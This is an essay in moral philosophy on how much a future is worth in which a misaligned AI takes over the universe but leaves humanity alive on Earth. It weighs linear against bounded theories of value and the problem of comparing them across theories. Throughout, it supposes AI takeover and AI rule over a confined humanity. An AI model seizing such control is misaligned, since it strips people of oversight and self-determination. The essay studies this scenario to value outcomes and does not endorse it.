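# What a humanity confined to Earth under AI control is worth under moral uncertainty

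## The outcome to be valued and the two kinds of theory that disagree about it

A misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) pursues goals its makers did not intend. If one or more such systems took control of the world, everyone might die, or people might live on under AI rule. The Earth is a tiny part of what an AI could eventually use in space, so an AI that cared even slightly about the beings already living here might leave them the planet. Humanity would then survive, perhaps in comfort and for a very long time, but it would never decide what happens anywhere else.

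How good that future would be depends on how much the size of a good world matters, which moral philosophers dispute. On some theories, a good world twice as large is twice as good, so a humanity that keeps one planet out of the whole reachable universe has lost practically all the value it could have had. On other theories, size stops mattering once there is enough of what makes life good, so humanity may have kept most of that value.

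Someone could know every fact about these futures and still not know which kind of theory is right, a condition called moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the nets would do but doesn't know whether she is morally required to buy them. A person's credence in a moral theory is how strongly they believe it, on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone torn evenly between two theories has credence 0.5 in each. People rarely have such exact credences, and the arguments don't require them.

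### Three outcomes

In extinction, humanity dies out and nothing of moral worth takes its place. In Earth-only survival, humanity lives on, confined to Earth, while AI controls everything else. In the full outcome, humanity directs the future and puts the reachable universe to very good use.

The essay *Sanctuary for Humans* distinguishes humanity's survival from its control of the future, and Earth-only survival is survival without that control. The full outcome requires more than control, since a humanity in charge of the stars could still waste them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes circumstances in which an AI might not spare people, such as an industrial race between several AIs where keeping humans alive would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. This affects how likely Earth-only survival is, but we can ask what it would be worth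 without settling how likely it is.

The full outcome is far larger in scale than Earth-only survival. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so most of the galaxies now visible are already too far away for even a light signal to reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that the region still within reach is a sphere 16.5 billion light years in radius, holding about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Other counts are lower. Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, in *A Map of the Universe*, put the number of stars that our radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10^21, and the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are open to colonisation. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter. A round figure of 10^22 stars is in the middle of Ord's range.

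*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) supposes that about 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star. With 10^22 stars, that makes 10^32 people alive at any one time, compared with roughly 10^10 on Earth. Including minds running on computers would make the first number enormously larger.

An AI in control of the stars might fill them with happy minds, miserable minds, or machinery of no moral interest, and on many theories its choice would matter more than anything happening on Earth. To keep the question of humanity's fate separate, every calculation below sets the value of the AI's own use of the cosmos to zero, whether humanity goes extinct or survives only on Earth.

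### Measuring value by gambles

"Most of the value" and "almost nothing" are imprecise without a way to measure how good an outcome is. The usual method is to compare outcomes with gambles. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, sets extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve at 1. It then scores any outcome between them by finding an equally good gamble between extinction and that best future.

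With the full outcome at the top of the scale, we can value Earth-only survival by comparing the certainty of it with a gamble that yields either the full outcome or extinction. If the chance of the full outcome is 99.99 per cent, the gamble is presumably better. If the chance is zero, the gamble is worse, because extinction is certain. Somewhere in between is a chance v at which the two options are equally good, and v is the share of attainable value that Earth-only survival keeps. A share of 0.8 means that Earth-only survival is exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of the full outcome with a 20 per cent chance of extinction.

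The procedure works only for theories whose rankings meet four conditions. Any two prospects must be comparable, and the ranking must not be circular. Mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison must not reverse it. There must also be a tipping point like v, with no sudden jump from worse to better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking that meets these conditions can always be expressed in numbers, with a gamble's value equal to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. Some respectable moral views fail one or more of the conditions, for instance because they treat certain goods as incomparable. A share may not exist for those views.

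A share can be low even when the outcome is wonderful for the people in it. Forethought illustrates this with the view that most good futures fall far short of the best one. On that view, people should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem marvellous in absolute terms. Most people find this hard to believe at first, and their reaction is a fair test of whether they accept what a low share implies.

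A person might judge that a 1 per cent chance of the full outcome is better than Earth-only survival, and also hold that nobody may impose a 99 per cent risk of death on eight billion people who have not agreed to it. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord distinguish axiology, which ranks states of affairs as better or worse, from the question of what anyone ought to do. The share belongs to axiology, so it does not settle whether anyone may take the gamble.

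### Linear and bounded theories

A linear theory is a moral theory on which attainable value grows in proportion to the resources used well. For example, another £20 spent on Alice's bed nets would protect another eight children, and on a linear theory protecting them is worth just as much as protecting the first eight. The best-known linear theory is total utilitarianism, on which the value of a world is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Bostrom calls such views aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare counts just as much however many other people are also living happy lives. A fixed group of people would probably benefit less and less from each additional star, so value grows in proportion to resources on these theories mainly because more resources can support more people.

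On a bounded theory, value approaches a ceiling, so more resources eventually add almost nothing. The first few copies of a novel make sure that it survives and that people can read it, while the millionth does hardly anything for either purpose. Similarly, someone might hold that once a flourishing civilisation has friendship, knowledge, art and happiness in great variety, repeating them in another galaxy adds little. Bostrom mentions diversity as a good that may behave like this, becoming harder to increase as the population grows.

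The ceiling has to apply to what humanity adds to the world. Forethought points out that if it applied to the universe as a whole, and the universe were already full of distant civilisations, humanity's contribution would cover only a very short stretch of the curve. A short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so the theory would be linear in practice despite its ceiling.

### A test case

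One set of numbers is enough to compare the different ways of weighing these theories. On the linear theory, the share of Earth-only survival is r = 10^-22. This figure credits humanity with a whole star system out of 10^22, although humanity would have only Earth. Counting only the sunlight that falls on Earth gives a much smaller share. In Ord's figures, that sunlight is about 2 × 10^17 watts, against 4 × 10^46 watts for all the starlight in reach, a ratio of about 5 × 10^-30. Counting all the Sun's light gives a share nearer 10^-20, because the Sun is brighter than the average star. With any of these figures, Earth-only survival is worth almost nothing on the linear theory.

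On the bounded theory, the share is b = 0.8. Forethought uses that figure in a worked example for a future it calls common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at any time live free and wonderfully happy on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. Those people may leave the planet, and no AI has taken the rest of the universe from them, so it is debatable whether Earth-only survival deserves as high a figure. A simple curve with the right shape is x/(x + 0.25), where x is the number of star systems in good use. One system gives 0.8, two give 0.89 and ten give 0.98, so all the remaining galaxies together can add only about 0.02.

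With this curve, the bounded theory's result depends heavily on giving the AI's activities a value of zero. If they were instead worth as much as a hundred flourishing star systems, whether or not humanity survived, the bounded theory's share for Earth-only survival would fall from 0.8 to about 0.01, because the AI's activities would already have brought total value close to the ceiling. The linear theory's share would hardly change. Assuming zero therefore favours the view that Earth-only survival keeps a great deal of value, and anyone who expects AI to create much of value through its own activities has reason to give that view less weight.

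Credence is evenly split between the two theories unless another figure is given.

### The share for someone who is unsure

Someone who accepts one theory outright can use the value it assigns to the outcome, either 10^-22 or 0.8, but someone who is unsure needs a way to combine the two. The most direct way is expected moral value, the average of an option's values under the different theories, weighted by credence in each. Greaves and Ord defend it as the method people already use for uncertainty about facts. It gives a theory more weight when more is at stake under that theory, much as a careful person insures against an unlikely fire.

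Averaging the two theories' values requires a common scale, but so far each theory has its own. The unit here is the difference in value between extinction and the full outcome on the bounded theory, and k is the same difference on the linear theory, measured in that unit. Losing the full outcome to extinction is therefore equally bad on both theories if k is 1, and a thousand times worse on the linear theory if k is 1,000. With extinction set at 0 on both, the values are as follows.

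| Outcome | Linear theory (credence p) | Bounded theory (credence 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Earth-only survival | k·r | b |
| Full outcome | k | 1 |

The expected moral value of Earth-only survival is p·k·r + (1 − p)·b, and that of the full outcome is p·k + (1 − p). A gamble that yields the full outcome with chance v, and extinction otherwise, is worth v times the value of the full outcome. The share is the v that makes this gamble equal to Earth-only survival:

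v = [p·k·r + (1 − p)·b] / [p·k + (1 − p)]

The result is a weighted average of r and b, so it always lies between them. The linear theory's weight is p·k/(p·k + 1 − p). Raising k has the same effect on this weight as raising the odds in favour of the linear theory, so that theory can largely determine the result even when p is small, if k is large enough.

With credence evenly split, the test case gives these shares:

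| k | Share v |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.008 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000008 |
| 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^-22 |

No other term in the formula affects the share as much as k does. With k held at 1, raising credence in the linear theory from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the share from 0.72 to 0.08, a factor of nine. Halving b halves the share. But with k at 10^22, a person would need a credence in the linear theory of about 10^-22 to get back to a share of 0.4, and hardly anyone could claim to be that sure about ethics. Two people can therefore agree on the astronomy, on both theories and on how plausible each is, but because they disagree about k, still disagree about whether Earth-only survival is worth two-fifths of the full outcome or practically none of it.

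### Why neither theory supplies k

The linear and bounded theories each fix the ratio of one gap in value to another on their own scale, but the numbers are a matter of convenience, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of a theory's values by a million leaves its ranking of outcomes and gambles unchanged. We can find how the two temperature scales line up by measuring the same glass of water on both, but we have no comparable measurement for moral theories.

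Greaves and Ord show what follows with a small example. Population A has four people with an average wellbeing of 50, for a total of 200. Population B has sixteen people with an average of 25, for a total of 400. Someone has credence 0.5 in the Total View, which values populations by their total wellbeing, and 0.5 in the Average View, which values them by their average. If we take the numbers at face value, B is 25 worse than A on the Average View and 200 better on the Total View, so its expected value is 87.5 higher. If we instead write the Average View's values in units a million times smaller, as 50 million and 25 million, the view still has the same implications for every choice, but A now has a far higher expected value than B.

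Finding a situation where the stakes are equal under both theories is not enough to remove the difficulty, because there may be many such situations to choose from. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with total and average utilitarianism. If the stakes are equal under both theories in a world with one person, then total utilitarianism determines nearly every decision about population in a world of billions. If the stakes are equal in a world of 10^100 people instead, average utilitarianism determines nearly all of those same decisions.

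Forethought's own example has the same problem. Forethought splits credence equally among three theories, one unbounded and two bounded. It values common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on the unbounded theory and 0.8 on each bounded one, then averages the three values to get about 0.533. This is the formula above with p at one third and k at 1. Forethought set k to 1, without saying so, by putting all three theories on a scale from 0 to 1, a scaling it calls "an entirely arbitrary choice".

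Several philosophers, including John Broome, have concluded that there are no true intertheoretic comparisons. Such a comparison states how large a value difference on one theory is in the units of another. If these philosophers are right, k has no correct value and an average over the two theories is meaningless. Those who want to keep the average must set k using something other than the two theories' rankings, either a case where both theories plausibly have the same amount at stake or a rule that gives every theory equal influence.

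## The case that Earth-only survival is worth almost nothing

The argument for a tiny share starts with how many lives the rest of the universe could hold. Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which has roughly 10^13 stars, a billionth of the number in the test case. At 10^10 people per star, it could hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it means more than ten trillion fewer possible lives. If minds can run on computers, one star could support 10^25 of them, since it could power about 10^42 operations per second and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. A century's delay would then mean about 10^38 fewer lives.

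Bostrom concluded from these numbers that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses at most about 1 per cent of what they offer, while never settling them loses all of it. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of more than ten million years in return for cutting existential risk by one percentage point. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Earth-only survival fits that definition even if nobody dies, because the galaxies would never be settled.

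Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives almost the same case as an example of existential catastrophe: a misaligned AI creates a future of near-zero value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as people have done with giant pandas. The example assumes the near-zero value, so the reason for it has to come from the linear theory. Forethought points out elsewhere that, with 20 billion galaxies in reach, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future on a linear theory. A society confined to one planet would achieve far less.

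The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a more generous figure. If misaligned AI kept humans alive and happy but cared directly about nothing else they value, humanity might get about a millionth of the value that aligned AI would have brought, as judged by someone who cares about scale linearly. This is a rough guess that leaves out anything humanity might gain through trade. It is 10^16 times larger than the test case's r, but still almost nothing. Greenblatt also considered the objection that humans would waste the stars on themselves, and guessed that about half of their use would be selfish. That would halve the loss, which makes little difference beside a factor of a million.

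In the essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, sorted possible futures by how well they use the whole reachable universe. The top category requires at least 95 per cent of the future's potential value. Even "pretty good" requires filling the reachable universe with lives about as good as a fairly happy person's in 2022. Between that and an empty universe are two "meh" categories, one with a lot of conscious experience and one with little or none. A paradise on a single planet, with nothing of value elsewhere, would have to go into one of these.

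For misaligned AI, Soares put the odds at nine to one for the unconscious category over the conscious one, and gave each of the others less than half a per cent. These are quick personal guesses that reflect an expectation that such an AI would kill everyone. The categories matter more here than the odds, because they show that a ranking by scale can put a flourishing Earth and a dead one close together.

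### Who has to accept the argument from scale

Bostrom's argument assumes only that a person's welfare counts just as much however many other happy people exist and however late it comes. It doesn't depend on utilitarianism, or on pleasure being the only good. For someone who values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, a larger population can have more of all of them.

The first condition is the most attractive part of the linear theory. Linear theories are the only ones on which each large parcel of resources adds its value independently of what happens in the others. Consider a woman who lives in a distant galaxy. On a bounded theory, her life would be worth a great deal if hers were one of only two inhabited planets, but almost nothing if it were one of a trillion, although nothing in her life would be different. Defenders of the linear theory can fairly ask why people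 she will never meet should make her life matter less.

Bostrom notes that the conclusion holds even if only one significant part of the good is aggregative. Suppose someone is certain of a mixed theory, on which the value of a world is the sum of a bounded part, such as diversity, and a linear part, such as happiness. The share then follows the same formula as for a person unsure between two theories, with the weight of the linear part in place of credence in the linear theory. Someone who rejects pure total utilitarianism therefore still arrives at a very low share unless they also reject the linear part altogether or measure it in a unit that makes it extremely small.

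People who care only about those already alive have less reason to accept the argument. If nobody alive today could live long enough to use much of the cosmos, Bostrom reasons, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a terrible loss but one comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. Living people would then lose very little from confinement to Earth. But if they might live for billions of years and turn ever more resources into greater wellbeing, even a 1 per cent chance of such a life could have enormous expected value. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the corresponding loss is that a person with few resources could never grow to the level of the strongest AIs, because a given amount of matter can do only so much computing.

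This version of the argument works only if wellbeing keeps rising with resources, which is doubtful. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, although future technology might allow better uses of wealth. The argument based on the number of people does not depend on this assumption.

### Why a small credence can be enough

Greaves and Ord showed that a person who goes by expected moral value may still have to follow the linear theory even if it is probably false. They studied population axiology, the part of ethics that ranks outcomes containing different numbers of people. The total view implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which is that for any world of billions of very happy people, there is a better world with far more people in which every life is barely worth living.

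Almost everyone would like to avoid that conclusion, but impossibility theorems have shown that every theory that avoids it has some other unwelcome implication, such as a circular ranking or a preference for adding miserable people over adding happy ones. Greaves and Ord conclude that an honest enquirer has to be unsure which theory is right. They suggest that credence in the total view and its close relatives should probably be at least about 1 per cent.

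The following table lists the views compared. In each formula, n is the number of people who ever live and w is their average lifetime wellbeing.

| View | Value of a population |
|---|---|
| Total | w × n |
| Average | w |
| Variable value, first version | w × g(n), where g rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling |
| Variable value, second version | f(w) × g(n), where f also rises ever more slowly |
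| Presentism | Total wellbeing of the people who exist when the choice is made |
| Necessitarianism | Total wellbeing of the people who will exist whatever the choice |
| Critical level | (w − α) × n, where α is a fixed level of wellbeing |

The variable value views, which come from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, resemble the total view when the population is small and the average view when it is large. The bounded theory in the test case is one of these, with g(x) = x/(x + 0.25). Presentism and necessitarianism are person-affecting views, which are meant to capture the idea that making people happy is good but creating happy people is neutral. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above α, so adding a life that is somewhat worth living can make the world worse.

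Greaves and Ord say that one moral theory overpowers the others when its stakes are high enough to decide the ranking by expected moral value despite a low credence. Their simplest example adds one person, whose life is worth living but below the average, to an existing population. On the total view, the addition is worth the new person's wellbeing, however many others there are. On the average and variable value views, the harm shrinks towards zero as the existing population grows, because one person barely changes the average of a trillion people. The two person-affecting views are indifferent. Any non-zero credence in the total view therefore makes the addition an improvement in expected moral value if the population is large enough.

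This result reverses the intuition behind variable value views, which is that below-average additions are good in small populations and bad in large ones. Someone unsure between the total and average views will side with the total view in large populations and is more likely to side with the average view in small ones.

When whole planets or the whole future are at stake, the total view overpowers its rivals because its stakes grow without limit as the possible population grows, while the rivals' objections stay below some fixed size. Greaves and Ord worked through two numerical cases, splitting credence between the total view and a person-affecting view to keep the arithmetic simple.

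In the extinction case, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people per century, each living for a hundred years. That makes 7 × 10^13 future lives. Everyone now alive could give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime wellbeing to cut the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. Together they would give up as much wellbeing as 7 million whole lives contain, and the lower risk would save 700 million lives in expectation, which is 100 times as much. On the total view, the gain minus the loss is therefore 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. Anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1 per cent of their credence in the person-affecting view should favour the sacrifice.

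Their space-settlement case is closer to the choice between Earth-only survival and the full outcome. Humanity can settle one in a million of the planets in our galaxy, or about 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To start, people now alive must accept a 10 per cent lower quality of life for a hundred years. If one unit is a year of life for Earth's whole population at today's quality, the cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, and the benefit is 100,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 × 0.5, or a billion units. The benefit of settlement on the total view is therefore 100 million times its cost on the person-affecting view, so a relative credence of about 1 in 100 million in the total view is enough to favour settlement.

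These inputs could be far too optimistic and the result would still hold for most people. Even ten settlements lasting a thousand years each would give a ratio of about 50 to 1, so a relative credence of 2 per cent would be enough for it to hold. The full outcome uses 10^22 star systems rather than 100,000 planets in one galaxy.

The linear and bounded theories in the test case both rank the full outcome above Earth-only survival, and Earth-only survival above extinction. But they disagree about some gambles, such as a choice between certain Earth-only survival and a 1 per cent chance of the full outcome with a 99 per cent chance of extinction. On the bounded theory, certain survival is better by 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.79, while on the linear theory the gamble is better by about 0.01 × k. If credence is split evenly between the theories, the two options are equally good when k is about 79, and the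 gamble is better when k is larger.

Greaves and Ord's result in the limit holds for any way of matching the theories' units, as long as the match stays fixed as the population grows. Methods that give every theory equal stakes do not keep it fixed. The result also covers only theories that rank every pair of outcomes and assign meaningful sizes to the differences between them. It does not specify how large a population has to be before overpowering begins, because that depends on k.

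### Critical levels and suffering

Critical-level views, like the total view, can outweigh other theories in large populations, because their stakes also grow in proportion to the number of people. Credence spread over several of them acts like credence in a single view whose critical level is their weighted average. For example, suppose someone has credence 0.4 in the total view and 0.1 in a view with critical level α. For a population of n people with average welfare w, these contribute an expected value of 0.4wn + 0.1(w − α)n. This equals 0.5(w − α/5)n, the same as credence 0.5 in a view with critical level α/5.

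If people beyond Earth had lives worth only slightly more than nothing, a positive critical level could make a vast population worse than a small one, which would count heavily against leaving Earth. But the full outcome, by definition, puts the universe to very good use, so the lives in it would be well above any plausible weighted average of critical levels. The refinement therefore changes the size of the linear theory's stakes but not their direction.

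Views that give extra weight to suffering are a more serious challenge. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, argues that Greaves and Ord left out asymmetric views, on which creating a miserable life is worse than creating an equally happy life is good. The stakes on these views also grow without limit, so large numbers alone do not make the total view outweigh them. Suppose a happy life counts for a tenth as much as an equally intense miserable one. A civilisation then has negative value if more than one life in eleven is miserable, and it gets worse as it fills more galaxies.

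On such a moderate view, a cosmic civilisation with very few miserable lives would still have enormous positive value. On the strictest versions, no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering, but those versions also imply that human survival on Earth is worse than extinction. Asymmetric views therefore give good reason to doubt that settling space would be good, but much less reason to think that Earth-only survival has a large share of the value of a very good future.

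### One flourishing Earth as a common unit

Greaves and Ord's ratios of 99 and 100 million depend on a common unit for the total view and the person-affecting view. They found it by looking for a class of cases where the two views agree. Both views value longer or healthier lives for people who already exist, and they differ only over whether future people count as well. It is therefore natural to assume that a given improvement to an existing person's life is worth the same on both. Once that value is matched, each view's internal ratios fix all its other values.

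The two theories in the test case can share a unit in the same way if we assume that one flourishing Earth, compared with extinction, is worth the same on both. That value is 0.8 on the bounded theory and k × 10^-22 on the linear theory, so k = 8 × 10^21.

Earth-only survival is now worth 0.8 on both theories, so its expected moral value is 0.8 whatever the credences. The full outcome is worth 1 on the bounded theory and 8 × 10^21 on the linear theory. With credence p in the linear theory, the share is

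v = 0.8 / (8 × 10^21 × p + 1 − p)

| Credence in the linear theory | Share of Earth-only survival |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 × 10^-22 |
| 0.01 | 10^-20 |
| One in a million | 10^-16 |
| One in a trillion | 10^-10 |
| 7.5 × 10^-23 | 0.5 |

For Earth-only survival to be worth half of the full outcome, someone's credence in the linear theory would have to be as low as 7.5 × 10^-23, about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 73 or 74 times in a row. Few people could be that sure of anything in moral philosophy, and it is far below the 1 per cent that Greaves and Ord suggest as a minimum. Earth-only survival is still worth almost nothing on Greenblatt's more generous figure, which gives it a millionth of the value of the full outcome on the linear theory. If its own value is the same on both theories, it is worth about two millionths of the full outcome at even credence and one ten-thousandth at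 1 per cent credence.

The share is low because the full outcome becomes so valuable, while Earth-only survival keeps all the value it had on the bounded theory. People on Earth could have everything that a defender of the bounded theory hopes for. The linear theory adds only that 10^22 times as much of it could have existed elsewhere.

Forethought finds a common unit by starting from suffering instead. Many people who think that good things have a ceiling do not think that bad things have a floor, because a terrible world seems to become twice as bad when it becomes twice as large. Suffering therefore seems to be equally bad on an unbounded theory and on a theory with a ceiling only on goods. In Forethought's example, the worst future is as bad as the best future is good on the unbounded theory, and 10,000 times as bad as the best future is good on the theory with a ceiling. If the worst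 future is equally bad on both theories, the best future is worth 10,000 times as much on the unbounded theory, so k is 10,000. A theory with both a floor and a ceiling can then be put on the same scale by giving the best future the same value as it has on the theory with only a ceiling.

With that unit, the average over Forethought's three theories gives common-sense utopia a share of (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/(10,000 + 1 + 1), or about 0.00026, down from 0.533 with k at 1. The inputs are only illustrative, but two different points of agreement, one about good lives and one about suffering, both lead to a large k.

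### What sceptics of comparison reply

MacAskill and colleagues describe several arguments that moral theories cannot share a unit of value. The most general is that each theory's scale is arbitrary. They reply that this argument would also rule out comparisons that seem obvious. For example, two utilitarians might agree completely about human beings and disagree only about whether animals count. Saving a human life surely matters equally on both views, but the argument implies that this comparison makes no sense.

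Other sceptics point to cases in which a natural-looking common unit for two moral theories leads to absurd results. Brian Hedden imagines a policy that raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness. If a unit of total wellbeing is worth as much as a unit of average wellbeing, adopting the policy has the higher expected moral value unless credence in the average view is above 99.99999999 per cent. Hedden thinks this is crazy. MacAskill and colleagues reply that such examples show at most that some pairs of theories lack a good common unit. Philosophers separately dispute whether expected moral value is discredited if it lets one theory dominate another in this way.

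A third objection is harder to answer for the test case. Prioritarians hold that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off, and utilitarians hold that equal benefits always matter equally. If both theories give the same weight to benefits to the badly off, prioritarianism gives less weight to benefits to the well off. If they instead give the same weight to benefits to the well off, prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits to the badly off. MacAskill and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these comparisons. The linear and bounded theories differ in much the same way, but over the size of civilisation rather than how well off a person is. Someone who gives up the bounded theory for the linear one might raise the value they place on distant galaxies to what they used to place on the first Earth, or lower the value they place on the first Earth to what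 they used to place on distant galaxies.

We can calculate how much depends on that choice using the test case's curve. Suppose credence is evenly split between the theories, and they agree about the value of adding one more flourishing star system to a civilisation of a given size. The results are as follows.

| Systems already flourishing | k | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^-22 |
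| 1 | 9 × 10^20 | 10^-21 |
| 1 million | 2.5 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^-10 |
| 50 billion | 1 | 0.40 |

A share of 0.40 would require the two theories to agree about the value of adding one more system to a civilisation that already had fifty billion, roughly a tenth of the stars in an average galaxy on the test case's figures. Nobody has experience of such a choice, because every life anyone has saved or lost was on a planet whose whole population fits into the first row or two of the table. If the theories instead agree on our judgements about existing people, k is around 10^21 or 10^22, and where it falls in that range makes no practical difference. This is the strongest reason to prefer the common unit, although it does not prove that the theories must agree on the cases we know best.

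If a person is also unsure about k, the result of averaging over its possible values depends on which theory's scale stays fixed. Suppose someone gives k a 1 per cent chance of being 8 × 10^21 and a 99 per cent chance of being 1, with credence still evenly split between the theories. If the bounded theory's scale stays fixed, the large value dominates the average, and the share is about 10^-20. If the linear theory's scale stays fixed, a large k makes the bounded theory's stakes tiny, so that possibility hardly affects the average, and the share is about 0.40. Uncertainty about k therefore doesn't automatically favour the linear theory, and a defender of the low share needs a positive argument for the large value of k.

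MacAskill warns more generally that nobody can move straight from moral uncertainty to a particular practical conclusion, because people can reasonably compare theories in several ways. But Gustafsson shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that refusing to compare theories also causes problems. A person who always acts on the theory they find most plausible may, over a series of choices, do worse by the standards of every theory they have any credence in, and several other methods that avoid comparisons have the same problem. Scepticism about comparison doesn't support a high share either, because without an average, the case for the higher figure has to rest on the bounded theory's own merits.

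## The case that Earth-only survival keeps most of what matters

Variable value views hold that an extra person adds more value to a nearly empty world than to a crowded one. Hurka (1983) argued in *Value and population size* that such views have more attractive consequences than the total or average view in a wide range of cases. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later discussed a similar theory. On these theories, the people who could live on Earth may be enough to bring the value of a population close to its upper limit.

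Whether Earth's future population is large enough to secure most of the possible value depends on how quickly value levels off as people are added. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimate that 10^17 people would live on Earth if ten billion were alive at any time, each lived for a century, and the planet stayed habitable for another billion years. Suppose the value of n people is n/(n + h), where h is the number of people needed to reach half the maximum value. If h is 10^11, roughly the number of humans who have ever lived, Earth-only survival achieves 99.9999 per cent of the maximum. If h is 10^20, it achieves 0.1 per cent. The test case's figure of 0.8 corresponds to an h of 2.5 × 10^16.

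People who share the intuition about crowded worlds are probably thinking of populations in the billions, which suggests a low h, though the intuition doesn't determine an exact figure. But h can't be too low. If it were a billion, the people who have already lived would have brought value to 99 per cent of the ceiling, and even extinction would prevent very little further value.

Person-affecting views also give a high share, close to 1 if the people alive when AI takes over would have long and comfortable lives in either outcome. Broome (2005) thinks most of us have the instinct behind these views, and mentions the easy explanation that each new person leaves less of the Earth's resources for everyone else. That explanation doesn't apply to people in other galaxies, so anyone whose instinct comes only from worries about crowding has no reason to extend it to the full outcome.

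Other goods don't seem to come in amounts. Fanciullo reports that the philosopher Johann Frick thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and cultures are, and that responding properly to this value includes being disposed to ensure humanity's survival. People can value a cathedral without wanting as many cathedrals as possible. One planet also has room for friendship, music and science. But Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that we can be confident humanity's survival is good without knowing how good it is. For Frick's view to support the claim that Earth-only survival keeps most of what matters, preserving humanity must also matter far more than all the good things humanity could go on to create.

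### What refusing a gamble shows

The strongest support for a ceiling on value is an intuition that Forethought reports. No future seems so good that a 0.1 per cent chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. On a linear theory, the gamble is much better than the guarantee, and would still be better if the chance were one in 100,000.

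Refusing the gamble implies that common-sense utopia has a share above 0.001. This is incompatible with the linear theory, but it falls far short of establishing a share of 0.8. To support that figure, a person would have to refuse even a 79 per cent chance of the full outcome. Someone who would accept the gamble at even odds puts the share no higher than 0.5.

In a discussion with Greenblatt, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett compared a 99 per cent chance of controlling 1 per cent of the universe with a 10 per cent chance of controlling 90 per cent of it, where failure in either case means controlling none. The expected fractions are 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so the riskier gamble is about nine times better if value is linear in the fraction controlled. Barnett accepted that it is better on a calculation sensitive to scale, but from a personal perspective he preferred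 the safer gamble under a wide variety of assumptions.

On the test case's bounded theory, 1 per cent of 10^22 star systems is practically as good as all of them, so the safer gamble is worth about 0.99 and the riskier one about 0.10. But someone can share Barnett's preference without believing that value has an upper limit. If value grew with the square root of resources, the safer gamble would still be worth more, at 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 compared with 0.10 × 0.949 = 0.095, yet Earth-only survival would keep only 10^-11 of the total value. Someone could therefore be content with 1 per cent of the universe, which is 10^20 star systems, and still think a single planet is worth almost nothing.

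People may also refuse these gambles because they are bad at imagining large numbers. Forethought notes that the amount people will pay for a charitable programme often depends little on how many people it helps. If that is irrational, indifference to the size of a civilisation may be irrational too. Forethought also suggests that a future just within our reach seems nearly perfect only because we have never lived in it. Once people got used to it, they might see how much better things could be.

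Many people who think there is a limit to how good things can get think there is no limit to how bad they can get, so bad judgement about numbers is probably not the whole explanation. Forethought describes a solar system full of beings in excruciating suffering, and a technology that will either end the suffering painlessly or make it ten times larger. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, using the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of ending the suffering is above 90 per cent. People who find that threshold about right have noticed the difference in size, and they judge that such differences matter less for good lives.

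### What life under AI control is worth

People in Earth-only survival can't leave the planet, unlike people in common-sense utopia, and AI could take away whatever freedom they have on Earth. How much this lowers b depends on what makes a life go well.

According to hedonism, wellbeing is pleasant experience, so confinement is bad only if it feels bad, and b could stay at 0.8. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, how bad confinement is depends largely on whether people want to govern themselves. Forethought warns that people could engineer their own and their children's preferences until they were highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances, and an AI in charge of humanity could do the same to them. On an objective list theory, goods such as autonomy and knowledge benefit people whether or not they enjoy them. Forethought describes a future full of "happiness machines", which live in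 bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. On this view, that future might have almost nothing of value.

Earth-only survival need not be bleak. An AI might let people run their own elections, courts and schools. Most people today have no say over other planets and don't feel that this ruins their lives. But philosophers in the republican tradition hold that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if they never use it. On this view, humanity would be unfree however kindly the AI treated it.

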